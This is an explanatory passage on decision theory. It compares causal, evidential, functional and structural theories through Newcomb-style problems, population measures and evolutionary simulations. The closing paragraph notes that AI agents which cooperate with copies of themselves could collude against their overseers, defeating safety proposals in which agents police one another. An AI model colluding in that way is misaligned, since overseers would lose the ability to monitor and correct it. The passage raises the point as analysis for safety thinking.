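This position is consistent and has parallels outside decision theory. MacAskill points out that some people would do less good if they believed in utilitarianism, perhaps because others would see them as manipulative. Utilitarianism could then imply that they should not believe it, and it might still be the correct account of which acts are right. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. In chess, checkmate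 determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will usually lose to one who follows sensible rules about developing her pieces.

If causal decision theory is only a criterion of rightness, it doesn't have to recommend that anyone reason by it. Yudkowsky and Soares want the correct theory to be one that an agent would choose to follow, so they have to show that a decision theory must also be a good decision procedure. They already assume this in how they use the word "rational".

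Unlike the agent in Parfit's hitchhiker, the man in Parfit's example who has taken the drug isn't weighing reasons for and against opening the safe. Schwarz describes binding similarly in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. An agent that has bound itself to take one box carries out its plan like an automaton and doesn't decide anything when the time comes. A rational agent may therefore end up taking one box, although it could never rationally decide to.

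An FDT agent, however, weighs its options and decides to pay the driver, knowing that he can't force it to. The defender of the second claim has to show that this reasoning is good and doesn't merely have the same effect as a drug. It isn't enough that the traveller would have died without the reasoning, because the man with the robber in his house might also have lost his children without the drug.

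### Advice about acts and advice about commitments

Perhaps CDT evaluates acts, while FDT describes the commitments or dispositions an agent should have. On this reading, the traveller should be someone who pays, even though paying is the worse act. Someone who accepts this reading keeps the first and third claims and rejects the second.

MacAskill proposes a version of this called global CDT. It applies CDT to anything we might evaluate, including acts, rules and character traits, and the right one in each case is whichever has the best expected effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act. But the right sort of person to be may still be someone who cooperates, because other people can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with.

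Global CDT agrees with FDT less often than this suggests. In Bomb, the predictor is dead, so nothing the agent does to its character now can affect her prediction, and the disposition with the best effects from now on is to take Right. Global CDT recommends a disposition to pay the driver only if the traveller can acquire it before the driver judges him. It does not recommend this to a traveller who was unconscious when the driver found him, whereas FDT recommends that he pay.

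To get all of FDT's recommendations, we would have to evaluate commitments from before every prediction, including predictions made before the agent existed. We could then describe an FDT agent as keeping a general promise to do whatever it would have been best to promise. Many people may find it easier to accept that an agent should honour such a promise than that burning to death is in her interest. But this description doesn't settle which box she should take, because she never made the promise, and even if she had, she would still need a reason to keep it when facing the bomb.

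People could make the general commitment now, before they meet any more predictors. Schwarz doubts that this is clearly a good idea. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has filled the opaque box if and only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. If the predictions are perfect, an agent committed to one-boxing in the original problem gets $1,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, and a committed two-boxer gets $1,001,000.

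A commitment to one-boxing gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, so it is worth making only if the agent thinks the original problem is at least slightly more likely. One commenter argued that the original is far more likely, because people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character and seldom reward them for being untrustworthy. Schwarz suspects that such examples assume people care only about money. Most people also care about honesty and their reputation, so they may keep a promise without any commitment to one-boxing.

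*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* claims that decision theory is about which choices are rational, and that which dispositions to have is a separate question. A critic of the essay replied that this settles the dispute by definition. The criticism seems fair if the definition is the only argument against FDT, but in the bomb problem the agent still has to choose between two acts.

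One reason not to divide the subject in this way is that an agent's decisions at different times normally serve the same purposes, and good advice shouldn't make them work against each other. If a theory recommends that the traveller in the desert become someone who pays, but counts paying as a mistake once he reaches the city, his earlier self has to treat his later self as an opponent. A single theory that covered both decisions could avoid this conflict.

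This argument supports the second claim only if the agent's purposes are the same on both occasions. In counterfactual mugging, someone may care only about how much money she actually has, not about what she would have received if the coin had landed tails. She can then refuse to pay without going against any purpose she still has. And unless an updateless theory specifies which of an agent's earlier beliefs count, the agent might not know which commitments it should keep.

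Many people find it attractive to pay the driver and to take Right in Bomb. An agent could do both by keeping a commitment it never made only if it has already received the benefit the commitment would have secured. The traveller has been rescued and the agent facing a full box has its million, so both keep the commitment. The agent facing a bomb has received nothing in return for taking Left, so it pays $100 to take Right. For the same reason, an agent following this rule refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

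The rule is incompatible with the third claim, because the traveller knows that paying will leave him poorer. It is also incompatible with the second, because before the prediction it would have been rational for the agent to bind itself to taking Left. The rule also doesn't protect the agent from blackmail. Someone who gets a blackmailer's letter has not had the benefit of being left alone, so under this rule she pays, and any blackmailer who knows this has a reason to write to her.

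## How to measure which theory does better

Comparing payoffs may not settle whether an agent should honour commitments she never made. Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by appealing to the utility its followers achieve on average over time, and Raghavan says that structural CDT does better than temporal CDT in a series of standard problems. But an average depends on which agents it includes, and people who disagree about the theories tend to disagree about which agents to include.

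### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000, as anyone can work out in advance, so one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis, a two-boxer, answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that he never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the box was already empty when he chose. He says irrationality was "richly pre-rewarded", since the predictor had reserved the money for people she expected to choose irrationally.

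In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells supports this reply with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is richer but wastes $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells thinks that if Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have, one-boxers are rich for the same reason Blue is.

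Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the comparison, because Blue's eyes would be blue whatever he decided. Newcomb's problem is fair by their standard, because any agent that predictably takes one box does well, whatever theory it follows.

Lewis didn't think his reply would convince one-boxers, and he called the result a standoff. Suppose the predictor announces that she will fill the box only for people she expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Her announcement gives that choice the better expected payoff, so EDT no longer counts it as irrational, and the story contradicts itself. An evidential decision theorist can therefore deny that a predictor could knowingly leave rational people poor in this way. The same argument works for FDT and structural CDT when the box is opaque, because both treat the prediction as depending on the agent's decision.

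Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. They have been on a game show where the smaller prize is $10,000 and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If each faced the boxes repeatedly, Erica would average $900,000 and Chloe $110,000. Chloe objects that Erica would see more full boxes. In Chloe's series, where one box in ten is full, one-boxing would average $100,000, while two-boxing in Erica's series would average $910,000. Erica says she creates her own opportunities by deciding to take one box. Chloe answers that the predictor could have made every prediction before the first round.

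Erica has to use a similar defence herself. In an earlier round, each contestant saw two transparent cups. Fred found $100 in the left cup because the predictor expected him to leave the $10 in the right cup, which he did. Erica found her left cup empty. Fred ended up richer, but Erica thinks he should have taken the $10. She says that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence.

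Schwarz, in a post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, traces these disagreements to what counts as facing the same choice. If agents face the same choice whenever they have the same information, one-boxers do better in the ordinary Newcomb problem. If everything outside the agents' control must also match, including the contents of the box, two-boxers do better. Defenders of FDT group agents who see a full box with agents who see an empty one, and by that comparison FDT does best in Transparent Newcomb. Schwarz prefers to hold the contents fixed, but admits that he can't justify this without assuming what his opponents deny, and thinks they have the same problem.

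### When the agent's rule determines the offer

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller who would refuse to pay usually dies in the desert and never gets to choose. A causal decision theorist can reply that travellers who pay had better opportunities. This is true, and among travellers who reach the city, those who refuse are $1,000 richer, so the theorist can still defend the act of refusing.

Equalising opportunities doesn't defend the rule of refusing to pay nearly as well, because the driver's offer depended on what the traveller would do once he was safe. If we give every traveller a ride, we remove the main consequence of the rule we are trying to evaluate. A temporal CDT agent still in the desert would agree, and would pay almost a million dollars to be bound to the rule of paying. Once in the city, it can say only that it is now choosing an act and that its rule has already affected the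 driver.

### A comparison with equal opportunities

Causal decision theorists have also looked for problems in which EDT agents end up poorer. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. Either way, EDT recommends the Red Sox, for an average loss of 70 cents, while CDT recommends the Yankees, for an average gain of 70 cents. In *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain'cha rich?’* (2012), Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent.

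Wells offers a replacement in which a fair coin gives everyone the same opportunities. The coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, and taking it for free is worth $1,000 on average. A predictor who has foreseen whether the agent will buy then sets a light:

| | She predicted "take for free" | She predicted "buy" |
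|---|---|---|
| Cheque | On | On or off, by coin toss |
| Bill | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is infallible and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If it buys the box, the box must contain the cheque, so buying is worth $3,000. Taking the box for free carries a one in three chance of the bill, so it is worth only $2,667. If the light is off, buying also looks better, at −$3,667 against −$4,000. The agent foresees that it would buy whether the light was on or off, so it pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A temporal CDT agent takes the box for free without paying the fee and gains $1,000.

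Wells aims this argument at EDT, but it also applies to structural CDT if the agent intervenes before conditioning. In this agent's graph, the light is a common effect of the coin and the agent's response, like the letter in XOR blackmail, so the agent calculates the same values as EDT and pays the fee. An FDT agent takes the box for free, because no response affects the coin. A structural CDT agent that conditions before intervening also takes it for free. So one form of structural CDT does worse than both FDT and temporal CDT, even on a comparison that two-boxers accept as fair.

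### Making a whole population follow one theory

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He imagines a policy-maker who could make everyone in a population follow the same theory, perhaps through education. The performance of a theory d is:

E(U(d))

Here U(d) is the utility that a randomly chosen agent would get if an intervention set its decision theory to d.

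He uses this measure to compare EDT and CDT with a theory he proposes, personal decision theory (PDT). As he defines them, CDT recommends the act with the best average effect in the population, while PDT recommends the act that would be best for the particular agent. Suppose smoking would be better for 60% of people and abstaining would be better for the rest, and each person's utility is 1 if they do what is better for them and 0 otherwise. If everyone followed CDT with correct beliefs, they would all smoke, and the average utility would be 0.6, compared with 1 under PDT.

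Sjölander proves that no theory outperforms PDT under two assumptions:

- Agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to calculate.
- A theory affects an agent's utility only through the act it recommends.

The proof is short, because PDT then gives each agent the highest utility any of its acts could bring. But the first assumption is very demanding for PDT, since each agent must know exactly what every act would bring it. Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same advice, including EDT.

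Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption. In Sjölander's graph, an arrow runs from the agent's theory to the prediction, because the predictor might notice traces of the theory in the agent's body language or neural activity, but no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. CDT and PDT recommend taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough. Sjölander also assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same predictions.

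Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when the policy-maker switches everyone from EDT to CDT. With x as the smaller prize and z as the larger, CDT and PDT outperform EDT if:

Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor stays 99% accurate after the switch, Δ is 0.98 and EDT does better by $979,000. If she bases her predictions on age and education, which the switch doesn't affect, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. Her record of accuracy before the switch could be the same in both cases.

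A theory that randomises may do better still. Suppose the predictor fills the box unless she thinks two-boxing is more likely than one-boxing. A theory on which everyone should toss a fair coin then averages $1,000,500.

Sjölander's measure evaluates rules. It changes the agent's theory and lets both the act and the prediction change in response, much as FDT does when it sets the output of a decision function. He rejects measures that compare only acts because those measures don't refer to the theories that recommend the acts. Someone who thinks an act is rational if it is the best one available given a fixed past can accept his calculations but deny that they measure whether the act is rational. The result also depends on when the policy-maker intervenes, because changing everyone's theory after the prediction makes Δ zero.

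The measure doesn't distinguish FDT from structural CDT in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Followers of either theory who know how the prediction depends on their reasoning take one box when Δ is above 0.001 and two boxes when it is below.

### An evolutionary contest

Topper puts FDT agents in a simulated population with other types of agents. In each generation, the agents play a game 100 times. Then 1% of them reproduce and 1% die, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. A further 0.1% switch to a random type. Topper hopes to use the results to answer people who see no point in reducing the chance of a bad situation when an agent is already in it.

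The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The defectors stand in for CDT agents. Each player receives a signal that identifies its opponent's type with 90% accuracy. FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, the average payoff is 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators.

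FDT came to dominate this population, but the result depended on the signal's accuracy. At 60% accuracy or below, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. Their advantage appeared at about 65%. When CDT agents started as a large majority, FDT still took over, but only because of mutation. Without it, CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

Topper's contest leaves out defectors that look like FDT agents, which could outscore real ones. A defector that looked like an FDT agent 90% of the time would average 9.4 against an FDT opponent, while a real FDT agent would average 6.7. Parfit's remark that it is better to appear trustworthy than to be trustworthy applies here too. The simulation also can't distinguish FDT from any other theory that produces the same behaviour. For example, a structural CDT agent whose causal graph included an arrow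 to the choices of similar agents could cooperate in the same cases.

In the second game, agents face Transparent Newcomb with prizes of $10,000 and $1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. On average, FDT agents win $9,910 and CDT agents win $1,100. FDT took over so quickly that the result after 200 generations was the same even when the population started with only CDT agents. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. If the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too similar, FDT agents also take both boxes and have no advantage. At 60% accuracy, they take one box only if the larger prize is more than three times the smaller.

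The third game is a guessing contest in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to match two thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guess at random. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will guess the same number as they do, while CDT agents ignore other CDT agents when they estimate the average. In the first round, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

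This is the weakest of the three results, because nothing in CDT prevents an agent from predicting what other CDT agents will guess. If both types of agent took everyone into account, both would guess 20 and do equally well. Topper acknowledges that the CDT agents' behaviour is rather shallow.

Raghavan's bandit problem provides a similar measure. It scores a way of choosing by the learner's total payoff over many rounds against an adversary.

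### Averaging over everyone or over those who see the million

MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can ask both EDT and CDT agents why they aren't rich in Transparent Newcomb. The answer depends on which agents are included in the average. Suppose 10,000 agents take one box if they see the million, as FDT recommends, and another 10,000 take both, as temporal CDT recommends. A structural CDT agent belongs to the second group if it intervenes first. Suppose also that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that everyone who sees an empty box takes the $1,000.

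| | Would take one box if full | Would take both if full |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who see a full box | 9,900 | 100 |
| Average payoff among them | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agents who see an empty box | 100 | 9,900 |
| Average payoff among them | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average payoff over all agents | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do better than one-boxers among agents who see a full box and equally well among those who see an empty one, but they do far worse overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because nearly all one-boxers see a full box and hardly any two-boxers do. The same reversal occurs in Bomb.

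An agent's rule affects whether it sees a full box, so the overall average is the right way to compare rules before the prediction. In temporal CDT's graph, the act doesn't affect what the agent has seen, which supports comparing acts only among agents who see the million.

Structural CDT can't easily use this defence. The structural agent avoided the bandit trap by refusing to compare payoffs within groups that its choice had affected. In structural CDT's graph, the full box is an effect of the agent's response, so an agent that intervenes first and then conditions on the full box makes that kind of comparison. An FDT agent avoids this inconsistency by using the overall average even when it can see the million.

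### Agents that others can copy or inspect

How much these differences matter in practice depends on how often agents meet copies of themselves or accurate predictors. MacDermott and colleagues think people rarely face this situation but expect AI systems to face it often, because others can copy or inspect a system's source code or weights. Topper agrees that access to source code would make accurate prediction realistic, and adds that people can already read one another to some extent, as poker players do.

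Much like Sjölander's policy-maker, a developer who chooses a decision theory for a system before anyone inspects it has reason to care about the average over every situation the system will enter. However, the developer may not want the system to maximise its own utility when it deals with its copies. MacDermott and colleagues note that some safety proposals have several AI agents police one another and rely on them not to cooperate. Agents that cooperated with their copies could collude against the people overseeing them, and would still look more successful on a measure that counted only the agents' own utility.
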